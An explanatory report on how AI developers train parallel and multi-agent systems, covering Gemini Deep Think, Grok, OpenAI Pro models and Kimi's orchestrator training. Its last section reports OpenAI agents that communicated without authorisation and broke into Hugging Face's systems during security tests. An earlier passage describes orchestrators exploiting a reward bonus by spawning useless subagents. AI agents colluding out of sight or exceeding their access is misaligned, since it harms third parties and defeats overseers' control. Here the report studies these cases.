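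Google also says that it trained the model to work this way, using "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that encourage it to use "these extended reasoning paths". The Decoder treats this training as what separates Deep Think from earlier experimental methods such as self-consistency. Google's wording is ambiguous because it follows a passage about giving Gemini more time to think, so the training may have rewarded long reasoning, parallel reasoning or both. According to a line from the model card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the new techniques can draw on more data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. This describes the training problems, but not whether Google scored each line of reasoning separately or only the final combined answer. TechTalks also found no details of the algorithm. Google's announcement doesn't specify how many lines of reasoning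 run at once or how the system chooses between them.

Google reported better scores for later versions but said little about training. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) credits parallel reasoning for a score of 45.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and does not mention training. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reported 84.6 per cent on the same test after an upgrade in February 2026, against 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The December version, which scored 45.1 per cent, already reasoned in parallel, so adding parallel reasoning can't explain the rise. The gap between Deep Think and the ordinary model could come from parallel attempts, longer thinking or different training. The gap is much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, where Deep Think scored 81.5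 per cent and the ordinary model 81.0.

### Grok Heavy and Grok's multi-agent mode

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) attributes Grok 4 Heavy to progress on "parallel test-time compute", which means running extra computation side by side while the model answers a question. xAI reports that Heavy was the first model to pass 50 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scoring 50.7 per cent on the text-only part.

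The same announcement describes reinforcement learning only for Grok 4 itself. xAI used a cluster of 200,000 processors to train the model to reason, and also trained it to use tools such as web search. The announcement does not link this training to comparing several agents' work. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported at the time that xAI had not published a model card or disclosed its training methods.

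xAI's newer mode is more like an orchestrated team. Vercel, a cloud company that offers the model to developers, dates the release of Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent to 9 March 2026. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, a guide last updated in November 2026, either 4 or 16 agents discuss a request and a leader writes the answer. The agents can specialise in searching, analysis or writing up findings, so they do not all attempt the same thing. Developers who use OpenAI's software to call the model choose the number of agents through the "reasoning effort" setting, with low or medium effort giving 4 agents and high effort giving 16.

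The mode works only with a model named grok-4.20-multi-agent, which the guide describes as "optimized for orchestrating multiple agents" without explaining how xAI optimised it. The separate name might mean separately trained weights, or just the usual weights run in a different harness. Outsiders can't learn much from the agents' conversations either, because xAI returns the subagents' reasoning and tool calls only on request and in encrypted form.

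### OpenAI's Pro models

Of the three, OpenAI is the clearest that its parallel product uses the same weights as the standard model. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, the successor to o3 Pro, as gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) likewise calls GPT-5.5 Pro "the same underlying model" in such a setting. The Pro versions therefore have no extra training of their own, though OpenAI may already have trained the shared model to compare or merge attempts.

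It is less clear how OpenAI turns the attempts into one answer. A commenter on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* suggests that outsiders can get fairly close to a Pro model by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best response. The commenter recommends asking for a summary of the reasoning with each answer, because OpenAI hides the full reasoning and the selector would otherwise have little to judge by. This is a reasonable guess at the design, but the commenter could not see OpenAI's software.

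A model can behave differently in the parallel setting even if its weights are unchanged. OpenAI did not repeat its GPT-5 safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the ordinary model's results strong proxies. It mostly took the same view for GPT-5.5, but tested the Pro version separately in some cases where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

There is less evidence for the newest models. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra Pro*, a listing from a company that resells access to models, describes Astra Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning mode set to "pro". A typical request uses far more reasoning tokens and costs several times as much. The listing does not specify whether those tokens come from parallel attempts or one longer line of reasoning. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry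 in a software directory, reports that OpenRouter also lists a Pro variant of that model, at the same list price.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a separate feature for developers that works more like Claude Research, with a root agent as the orchestrator. By default, up to three subagents can work at once, and they all use the same model as the root agent. A developer could use it for parallel attempts, since OpenAI suggests it for exploring separate approaches to one problem, among other uses, but the root agent decides how to divide the work.

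### What changes when training covers the merged answer

Training each attempt separately can produce attempts that combine poorly. The model in the last row of the table is always right on six questions in ten and always wrong on the rest. Suppose a second model has a 0.5 probability of being right on each attempt at every question, independently of its other attempts. Training that scores single attempts favours the first model, by 60 per cent to 50. With five attempts and a perfect selector, the second model reaches 96.9 per cent and the first stays at 60. With a majority vote instead, the first model is again better, by 60 per cent to 50.

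The best way to make an attempt therefore depends on how it will be used, just as the writer's best habit in the earlier example depended on the searcher. A developer can address this by training the step that produces the attempts, the step that merges the answers, or both.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) introduces AggLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learns to merge answers from a frozen model. Reinforcement learning rewards AggLM when the merged answer is correct. On four benchmarks, it scored three to seven points higher than both majority voting and the same base model prompted to merge answers without the extra training. The second comparison is more informative here because it shows what the training added to the same model.

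The paper also tried selecting answers with larger models, the AceMath reward models, which score mathematical solutions and have 7 or 72 billion parameters. These often did worse than a plain vote. They did better than voting when the candidates came from a weaker model that answered without extended reasoning, where voting scored between 7 and 18 per cent. This is probably because a vote rarely picks the right answer when most attempts are wrong, while a scorer can still find the occasional correct one. AggLM beat both methods in that test and on solutions from stronger models than the one that supplied its training data.

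However, a frozen solver can't learn to write more useful candidates. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) moves closer to joint training by using one model to both write the candidates and merge them. For a problem x, the model writes m candidates, y₁ to yₘ, then reads the problem with all the candidates and writes a merged solution, ỹ. The reward is 1 if the merged answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The candidates always come from the current version of the model, so it trains on merging the kind of candidates it will get in use.

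The paper claims that this teaches the model to produce candidates well suited to merging, but the merging reward it describes supports a weaker claim. That reward goes only to the merged solution, so it reinforces the model's choices while merging and affects how the model writes candidates only because both jobs use the same weights. If a candidate has a wrong final answer but contains an idea that makes the merged solution possible, the merging reward gives no direct credit for writing that idea. Unless the separate reward for candidates takes the merged answer into account, the model learns to use good candidates more directly than it learns to write them.

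Adaptive parallel reasoning uses one outcome to train both a model's parent reasoning thread and the child threads it creates. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2025) let a model decide when to split its reasoning into parallel threads. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of the same kind, defines the process formally. Besides writing text, the model can spawn and join threads. Spawning creates one or more child threads, which can't read each other's work. At the join, the system collects their results, perhaps just by concatenating them, and returns them to the parent thread, which continues reasoning.

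Since parent and children all follow one policy, the ordinary policy gradient extends to the whole tree of threads:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ( ∇ log π_θ(a₀) + Σⱼ ∇ log π_θ(aⱼ) ) ]

Here a₀ stands for the parent's actions, including its decisions to spawn and join, aⱼ for the actions of child j, and R for the score of the final answer. A child that supplies a useful partial result gets credit when the parent succeeds. The parent also learns when splitting is worthwhile, which it couldn't learn in a harness that always makes five attempts. However, credit assignment is noisy, as it is with any shared reward.

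Pan and colleagues taught their model to work in threads with supervised training, then improved it with end-to-end reinforcement learning. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their method scored 83.4 per cent and beat the comparison method at the same context length. The experiment shows that joint training of threads can work on a narrow task. They left general reasoning tasks and pretrained language models, the kind all these products use, to future work.

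### Which arrangement the products use

We classify a product by which weights, if any, the developer updated using the score of the merged answer. The product counts as jointly trained if the developer updated the weights that every attempt uses, and as assembled if the developer updated none. A product with a separately trained selector could instead count as orchestrator-only training, as AggLM does, if we treat merging answers as the orchestrator's job.

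None of the three developers discloses whether it used joint training, so all of these products are undetermined. The evidence for joint training is strongest for Deep Think, because Google says it used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use its extended reasoning paths. Grok 4 Heavy looks more like an assembled team, since all the training that xAI describes could have been done with one agent at a time. For Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, the separate model name and the word "optimized" make training for teamwork slightly more plausible.

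The Pro setting in GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 adds computation without changing the weights, so judged by that setting alone, the Pro versions also look assembled. But OpenAI says elsewhere that some of its training episodes involve several agents, so a model that Pro shares with the ordinary product may already have learned from working with other agents.

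## Kimi Agent Swarm: a trained orchestrator with frozen subagents

Moonshot AI has disclosed which agents it trained on the team's result, while Google, xAI and OpenAI leave this unclear for their products. Its Kimi K2.5 model, released on 27 January 2026, has a mode called Agent Swarm in which the model directs up to 100 subagents. In the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot describes training the orchestrator and freezing the subagents, a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

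### One episode of training

An episode starts with a task, such as collecting facts from many websites. In Moonshot's published configuration, the orchestrator has tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two for managing a team. It uses one to create a subagent by writing a name and a system prompt, and the other to assign work to a subagent it has created. It can make several assignments at once, and the subagents work in parallel, each in its own context. Each subagent returns a single message when it finishes. Moonshot doesn't fix the roles or number of subagents in advance.

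The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through its training. To save computation, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and switched to larger ones later. The orchestrator receives a subagent's message as an observation, just as it receives a page of search results. The message can change what the orchestrator does next, but the training program computes no gradient for the words in it.

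The program then scores the episode and updates only the orchestrator. It uses the ordinary policy gradient, with the average reward of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. PARL counts only the orchestrator's own actions, omitting the terms that adaptive parallel reasoning adds for every child thread. The program also skips any token whose probability has shifted too far since the model generated it, which Moonshot found essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

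A demonstration with the finished model shows the same division of labour. A user supplied 32 video files containing 24 hours of computer gameplay and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per file, and each saved a list of events. The orchestrator then read all the lists, created nine more subagents to cut clips, and built the page. Its reasoning refers to a file of instructions that told it to use parallel subagents for large videos, so at least in this demonstration, prompting produced some of the behaviour that Moonshot credits to training.

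### The reward, and the problem of serial collapse

Moonshot defines the reward for a solution y to a task x as

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, scores the success and quality of the solution. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it according to how many of the assigned subtasks get finished. Moonshot lowers the weights on these two bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

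The first bonus is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. For example, with invented numbers, an orchestrator might score 0.40 working alone and 0.30 when it first tries to delegate, because it writes poor instructions. Training on r_perf alone would then make delegation rarer until hardly any rollouts included subagents, leaving too few for the orchestrator to learn to write better instructions that would have scored 0.60.

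If the bonus adds 0.20 to every attempt that uses subagents, delegation gets a total reward of 0.50, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and its instructions improve. If delegation reaches 0.60 on r_perf by the time the bonus is gone, it still beats working alone. On tasks where delegation never gets past 0.40, the orchestrator goes back to working alone, as it should.

The orchestrator can also exploit the bonus for creating subagents by creating many with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish bonus is meant to prevent this, but I expect it to only partly succeed, since pointless subtasks are often easy to finish. Lowering both bonus weights to zero prevents it more reliably. Moonshot does not publish the starting weights or how fast they fall, so outsiders can't reproduce the schedule.

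Moonshot also wrote synthetic training prompts that favour teamwork because a lone agent would struggle to complete them within its step limit. They include wide searches over many independent sources, problems with several lines of reasoning, work with long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel. Moonshot reports that accuracy on the training tasks and the average amount of parallel work both rose smoothly during training.

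### Counting steps along the critical path

A limit on the total number of steps would give the orchestrator little reason to delegate, because ten subagents taking ten steps each use as many steps as one agent taking a hundred. Moonshot instead limits what it calls critical steps. It divides an episode into T stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, and if it launches a group of subagents, the stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes. The measure is

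CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

where the sum runs over stages 1 to T, S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t (usually one), and S_sub,i(t) is the number that subagent i takes in that stage.

Suppose a task has three parts that need 12, 20 and 7 search steps, followed by one step to write the answer. An orchestrator that delegates all three parts at once spends one step launching the subagents and waits 20 steps for the slowest. It then writes the answer in a second stage of one step, for a total of (1 + 20) + 1 = 22 critical steps. A single agent working alone needs 12 + 20 + 7 + 1 = 40.

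| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 40 | 40 |
| Three subagents take 12, 20 and 7 steps | 22 | 41 |
| Four subagents, with the 20-step part split into two of 10 | 14 | 41 |
| Three subagents as before, plus one that repeats finished work for 15 steps | 22 | 56 |

With three subagents, the team is only 1.8 times as fast as the lone agent, because two of them finish early and wait. Splitting the longest part raises the speedup to 2.9 times. Training on this measure therefore teaches the orchestrator to balance the workload, as Moonshot intends.

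The last row shows a weakness in the measure, because the fourth subagent wastes 15 steps but the number of critical steps stays at 22. Moonshot observes that useless subagents bring little benefit under this measure, but it doesn't penalize them either, as long as they finish before the slowest useful one. A customer who pays for tokens would still be charged for the wasted steps. The measure also treats every step as equally long, although a slow web page can take many times as long to load as a fast one.

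### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

Moonshot's first reason for freezing the subagents is that credit is ambiguous. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well. With the subagents frozen, the training program doesn't have to divide the reward among several learners.

The reward is still noisy. Suppose an orchestrator splits a task perfectly into ten parts, and each subagent independently succeeds with probability 0.9. If the answer needs all ten parts, the team succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A perfect plan therefore fails about 65 per cent of the time, and only comparison with other attempts at the same task can show that it was good. Freezing the subagents also doesn't show which of the orchestrator's ten instructions helped. Only the orchestrator is updated, but the subagents' luck still affects the score. Moonshot AI's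 claim, in its help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, that all credit clearly belongs to the orchestrator's decisions when the subagents are frozen is therefore true only of which model is updated.

The second reason for freezing the subagents is that training all the agents at once is unstable. Moonshot compares the swarm to a football team that falls into chaos if all the players change tactics at once, which is an example of the moving-target problem. Frozen subagents keep responding to the same instruction in the same way on average, so what the orchestrator learns about them stays true. The exception is when Moonshot replaces small subagents with larger ones, which changes how the subagents respond, but Moonshot chooses when this happens.

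Freezing the subagents probably also saves a lot of computation, though Moonshot does not list this as a reason. Subagents produce most of the text in a large swarm, so excluding their output from training leaves far fewer tokens to compute gradients for.

Both of Moonshot's reasons are sensible, but the company reports no experiment in which it also trained the subagents and saw training fail. The M-GRPO project, using a different system, compared training only the main agent with training the main agent and subagents together.

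### What the swarm adds to the scores

Moonshot tested K2.5 with and without the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch, and its own benchmark. WideSearch tasks require long lists of facts, and the score combines how many required items the system finds with how many of its items are correct.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
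| WideSearch | 72.7% | Not reported | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | Not reported | 58.3% |

Moonshot emphasises the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, from 60.6 to 78.4 per cent. But the single agent in that comparison automatically failed any question on which it ran out of context. The middle column shows the same model's score when the harness deletes the whole history once it gets too long and lets the agent carry on. This crude fix alone recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The remaining 3.5 points are a better estimate of what the swarm adds, and are close to the 3.1-point gap between Anthropic's ten-agent team and its best single agent on the same benchmark.

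The single agent had no context management on WideSearch either, so part of the 6.3-point gain there may have the same explanation. The largest gain, apart from the uncorrected BrowseComp figure, is on the in-house benchmark. Moonshot designed its tasks, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words, to reward splitting up the work.

None of these comparisons holds computation equal. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100, so ten subagents could make a thousand tool calls on one question. Moonshot also reports that the swarm beats the context-clearing agent while using substantially fewer critical steps, but as the example above showed, a team can take few critical steps while doing much more work in total. For K2.6, the next version, Moonshot tells customers that a swarm task uses several times as many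 credits as an ordinary agent task.

The results also don't show how much PARL contributed, because Moonshot doesn't report a comparison with a swarm that used the same subagents and prompts but was led by a version of K2.5 without this training. Accuracy rose during training, which is some evidence that the orchestrator learned something useful. But if the accuracy curve covers the switch to larger subagents, better subagents account for some of the rise.

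### The claimed speed-up

Moonshot's figure of "up to 4.5 times" comes from WideSearch, where the company measured how long each system took to reach a target score. The lone agent took three times as long as the swarm to reach 30 per cent, and 4.5 times as long to reach 70 per cent. Comparing times at equal quality is reasonable for a claim about speed, but the two systems did not use equal amounts of computation.

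The swarm's execution time also grew as the targets rose, though more slowly than the lone agent's. Moonshot calls the swarm's time nearly constant, but on Moonshot's own scale it rose from about 0.6 to 1.6, while the lone agent's rose from about 1.8 to more than 7.

Moonshot AI explains in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that the reduction of 3 to 4.5 times is in critical steps, and that this reduces actual running time by up to 4.5 times. It also claims that the swarm cut total running time by 80 per cent in internal tests. That would make the swarm five times as fast, slightly more than the stated maximum, so one of the two numbers is probably rounded.

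All the scores and speeds so far come from Moonshot. Press reports such as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* attribute the speed-up claim to the company and add no measurements. An outside benchmark, *SwarmBench* (2026), tests how well different models perform as orchestrators. It measures the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved compared with doing the same work in sequence. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

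This result is a little awkward for Moonshot, which limited critical steps to teach K2.5 to save time rather than just keep many subagents busy. But the comparison is between two different models, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Sonnet 4.6 was trained to delegate. K2.5 may also have worked with unfamiliar tools and prompts. The result is consistent with PARL making K2.5 more likely to delegate, but it is weaker evidence that K2.5 divides work unusually well.

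### From K2.5 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and enlarged the swarm.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | Up to 100 | Up to 300 |
| Steps in one task | Up to 1,500 | Up to 4,000 |
| Steps per subagent if a task reaches both limits | 15 | About 13 |
| Claimed speed-up over one agent | Up to 4.5 times | Up to 4.5 times |

Moonshot claimed the same speed-up with 300 subagents as with 100. It may have carried the old figure over. Under the critical-steps formula, the speed-up would also stay the same if the slowest subagent already determined the finishing time, because the 200 extra subagents would help only if they took over some of its work.

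The subagents in K2.6 are still frozen. Moonshot's help page compares the swarm to a football team in which "the players are 'frozen'; only the coach is trained". A guide from the software vendor Verdent reports that the K2.6 swarm scored 7.9 points higher on BrowseComp than the K2.5 swarm, which would put the K2.6 swarm at 86.3 per cent. Both scores are Moonshot's own. Moonshot also changed the underlying model, so the gain does not measure the swarm architecture by itself, although Verdent treats it that way. Better subagents could explain the gain as easily as a better orchestrator, and Moonshot has not disclosed what it changed in training.

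There is less evidence for later models. In July 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, compared with about one trillion for K2.5. The help page with the football comparison covers K2.6, but Moonshot could have changed its method for K3.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the October model as a version of K3 with further post-training. Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator during post-training, so K3.1 Pro gave it another opportunity to change the method. The subagents were frozen up to K2.6, but whether they were also frozen for K3 and K3.1 Pro is an open question.

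### How far a better orchestrator can compensate

A trained orchestrator can make up for subagents that never learn from the team's result mainly by giving them better instructions or by using more of them.

Instructions can do a great deal, because a frozen language model still changes its behaviour when its prompt changes. In the earlier example of a searcher and a writer, the frozen searcher always sent short notes, and training the writer could raise the team's success only from 0.50 to 0.65. Now let the writer act as orchestrator and ask for full notes. If the searcher complies nine times in ten and the writer trusts what it gets, the team succeeds with probability

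0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77

The best jointly trained team reached 0.80, so a good instruction recovers most of the difference without changing the searcher's weights. If the searcher complied only half the time, the writer's best option would be to recheck everything, for a success rate of 0.70. The success of training only the orchestrator therefore depends heavily on how reliably the subagents follow instructions, which they have to learn in separate training.

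Using more subagents can make up for random mistakes. In the team that needed ten parts, each with a success probability of 0.9, the orchestrator could assign every part to two subagents. If their errors are independent and the orchestrator can recognise a correct result, each part succeeds with probability 0.99 and the whole task with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90 instead of 0.35. The team does twice the searching but takes hardly any more critical steps under Moonshot's measure. K2.6 similarly makes up for failures by reassigning work when a subagent fails or stalls.

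Neither remedy works well against mistakes the subagents share. If they all rely on the same kind of unreliable website, the second subagent repeats the first one's error, and the success rate stays near 0.35. Different system prompts may make the subagents a little less alike, but they can't add a skill the checkpoint lacks. The orchestrator may not notice the problem, since it sees only each subagent's final message. It has 15 steps for a BrowseComp question, so it can't repeat much of the searching itself.

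Training the subagents on the team's result could correct such a habit directly, if they sometimes behave differently and the team's score reflects it. Moonshot's results make it hard to tell how often this matters. The K2.5 swarm gets 21.6 per cent of BrowseComp questions wrong, but Moonshot does not report how many of those failures began with a bad plan and how many with a bad search.

It is unclear which weights the subagents use after training. Moonshot describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, which could mean the old checkpoint or the finished model. If they run on the finished model, the orchestrator's training has changed them too, because both roles share the updated weights. But that training did not reward them for being good subagents, and the orchestrator learned to work with an earlier version.

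Outsiders could investigate some of this because Moonshot has published K2.5's weights. A group with enough processors could continue training the model with the subagents unfrozen, which no customer can do with a closed model such as Opus 4.8. The obstacle is the cost of running and training many copies of a trillion-parameter model.

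## OpenAI: models trained in episodes with other agents

OpenAI also trains models alongside other agents, but it has disclosed much less about how than Moonshot, which published its reward formula and identified the agents it updated. OpenAI's clearest statement is in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a 26 August post about a security failure. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. But "for some fraction of samples" (rollouts), it turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with each other.

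In a longer technical report on the same incident, OpenAI adds that a model in these settings can launch a small number of subagents, and that the agents share information through a collaboration tool OpenAI provides. This setup is meant to let models divide up tasks and work quickly. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models this way.

### From hand-built teams to trained ones

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has said more about the reasons for this training. He helped develop o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and before that built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he called many existing multi-agent methods "very heuristic". He complained that they ignored the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods that improve with more computation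 eventually beat methods built on human design. He declined to explain what his team was doing instead.

The newsletter Understanding AI takes Brown to have meant strategies that need too much hand-holding. Its example is a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference that showed agents in a strict formal hierarchy. Cursor's hand-designed swarm would be another example. Its results are also partly evidence against Brown's view, because better coordination software alone raised its scores. But those gains came only after repeated redesign, which a trained team might avoid.

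Brown also said he used to think that an agent needed an explicit model of other agents, separate from its model of the rest of the world. By 2025 he thought that sufficiently capable models learn to understand other agents without one. If he is right, developers may be able to put several agents in the same episode and train them with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a special algorithm for teamwork.

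In interviews in September 2026, Brown described some of OpenAI's multi-agent training. According to Understanding AI's summary of the interviews, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

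We would expect this difficulty from solo training. A solo rollout rewards long, uninterrupted reasoning and contains no messages from other agents, so the model gets no practice in deciding which messages deserve attention. When a developer first puts such a model in a team, the messages may lower its score, and training could then teach it to ignore them before it has learned to use them. To get past a similar problem, Moonshot added a temporary bonus for creating subagents. OpenAI has not explained what it did. Brown mainly credits more general and more powerful models, though Understanding AI suspects that something else changed too. If general ability explains most of the improvement, an assembled team would also have improved once its developer swapped in the stronger model.

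### The fraction of samples

OpenAI gives no figure for the fraction of samples in which agents can work together. The fraction matters because one set of weights has to serve both kinds of episode. If f is the fraction with other agents, the training objective is

J(θ) = (1 − f) · E[R_solo] + f · E[R_multi]

In the earlier example of a searcher and a writer, short notes raised the searcher's solo score by 0.2, while full notes raised the team's score by 0.3 if the writer trusted them. Suppose the searcher can learn only one habit for both settings, and a fraction f of its training rewards the team's score. Full notes then earn more reward if 0.3f > 0.2(1 − f), or f > 0.4. Below 0.4, the searcher keeps sending short notes even though some of its training rewards the team's success.

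A language model can usually do better than this, because its context shows whether it has a collaboration tool. It can learn to send full notes when it has the tool and short notes when it doesn't. The fraction then mostly affects how fast it learns each habit. The separation is unlikely to be perfect, because both habits depend on the same weights, so an update from one kind of episode can change behaviour in the other.

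### Why training among other agents need not mean a team reward

OpenAI's description also does not specify whether the reward goes to the team or to each agent, or whether training updates the weights using every participant's actions.

| What the trainer scores | Whose actions produce updates | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The team's result | Every agent's | Joint training |
| The team's result | The root agent's | Orchestrator-only training, if the subagents stay frozen |
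| Each agent's own result | Every agent's | Training among other learners without a team reward |
| The root agent's own conduct, such as how well it delegates | The root agent's | Training in an environment that happens to contain other agents |

Agents can be trained with other agents without optimising a team reward, as two-player poker shows. One player's winnings are the other's losses, so R₁ + R₂ = 0 in every hand. A program can become very strong by playing against a copy of itself, with each copy learning from its own winnings. If the trainer rewarded both copies with the sum instead, the reward would always be zero and neither would learn anything. Brown told Latent Space that his team was interested in both collaboration and competition, so some of OpenAI's multi-agent episodes might set agents against each other.

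Individual rewards can also undermine cooperation when the agents aren't opponents. Suppose two copies of a model work on separate tasks and can ask each other for help. Answering raises the asker's chance of success by 0.20 but lowers the helper's by 0.05, because it takes time. If each copy learns from its own score, training encourages asking and discourages answering. Eventually neither copy answers, so asking becomes useless. If both copies learn from the sum of the two scores, training encourages answering, because it raises the sum by 0.15 on average.

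A team reward seems most likely for the episodes OpenAI describes. The agents work on the same task, Brown speaks of shared objectives, and OpenAI writes that collaboration is beneficial in this training. But collaboration would also be beneficial if only the root agent received a reward and used subagents to earn it.

It is harder to guess which agents' actions produce updates. In OpenAI's feature for developers, the subagents use the same model as the root agent. If they also share a model in training, and only the root agent's actions produce updates, the subagents can still receive the updated weights, but there would be no training signal about whether the updates made them better subagents.

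For example, let a be how brief the root agent's instructions are and b how brief the subagents' reports are, and let the team succeed with probability

J = 0.50 + 0.10a − 0.30b

Brief instructions help the team here, but brief reports leave out too much. An update based only on the root agent's actions follows ∂J/∂a = 0.10 and makes the model briefer. If the subagents' reports also become briefer, a and b rise together, and the team's success falls by 0.20 for each unit of brevity. Joint training with shared weights would follow the sum of the two derivatives, −0.20, and make the model less brief. A model might learn to be brief in one role and thorough in the other, but training only on the root agent's actions does not train it to do so.

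OpenAI's models have had multi-agent training, by the classification used for the other systems. They may also have been trained jointly, but the public description doesn't establish that.

### The Navier–Stokes team

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI launched 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and had an answer 88 hours later, according to Virani (2026) in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners. The agents used an unreleased model. The problem asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

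OpenAI claims this is a solution, but the prize is not yet settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers it, waits at least two years after publication and requires that mathematicians generally accept the solution. Virani also mentions a debate over how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided OpenAI to its starting point. If that guidance was important, part of the credit belongs to them rather than to the model or the team.

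In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel puts the run at 130 billion tokens and compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. A single copy of the model is a more useful comparison here. The average agent produced 13 million tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 per second. At that pace, one copy would need 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, to produce 130 billion.

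Brown nevertheless thinks the result came from a very powerful model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He sees a team as a way to run more computation in parallel when nobody wants to wait for one agent to finish. He told Patel that this is less efficient than one long line of reasoning, because no single agent has all the context.

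A lone agent would therefore probably need far fewer than 130 billion tokens. It would need about ten years if 90 per cent of the team's work was duplication and overhead, or about one year if 99 per cent was. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would let us choose between these figures.

Even the ten per cent is hard to interpret. If a weaker model could never have found the argument, however many copies OpenAI ran, then the strong model was necessary. If one copy of the strong model would have taken ten years, the team was also necessary to get an answer in September 2026. A percentage can't divide credit between two things that were both needed, for the same reason that the searcher and the writer had no fixed shares of their team's success. I read Brown's figure as a judgement about which of the two was harder to obtain.

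There is some reason to think the team mattered more than Brown allows. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己”*, a Chinese summary of the interview by 许, reports that he had been following a trend in the difficulty of the mathematical tasks that models can solve, measured by how long the tasks take people. Difficulty was rising about tenfold each year, and on that trend he expected models to solve a Millennium problem around 2028. The claimed solution came one or two years early, which is a factor of 10 to 100 on his scale. A team of 10,000 could account for some of that, but so could a model that was better than the trend predicted, or a poor forecast, since the trend rests on a handful of tests.

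OpenAI has not tested a smaller team for comparison. Brown said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that experiments with thousands of agents are very expensive. He told Patel that "we don't have very good science" on scaling teams to this size.

Another missing comparison matters more for deciding how to build a team. OpenAI would need to run the same number of agents on an equally able model that had never trained with others. Without this, we can't separate the benefit of running many agents from the benefit of having trained them to work together. According to 许, Brown said that the agents can organise their own division of labour, checking and hierarchy, whereas Cursor's engineers had to build much of that into their harness. This difference may come from joint training, but a strong model without it might also have organised itself with a good prompt.

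Some evidence also counts against Brown's view that the main benefit of teams is speed. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 17 September paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. The newsletter cautions that the result may not extend beyond a few examples. The result also concerns how agents perform together, so it doesn't show the effect of training them together.

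### Whether multi-agent training led to unauthorised communication

Some of the most specific evidence about the effects of OpenAI's multi-agent training comes from a failure in July 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this kind of unauthorised communication began during training, "due to generalization from multi-agent training".

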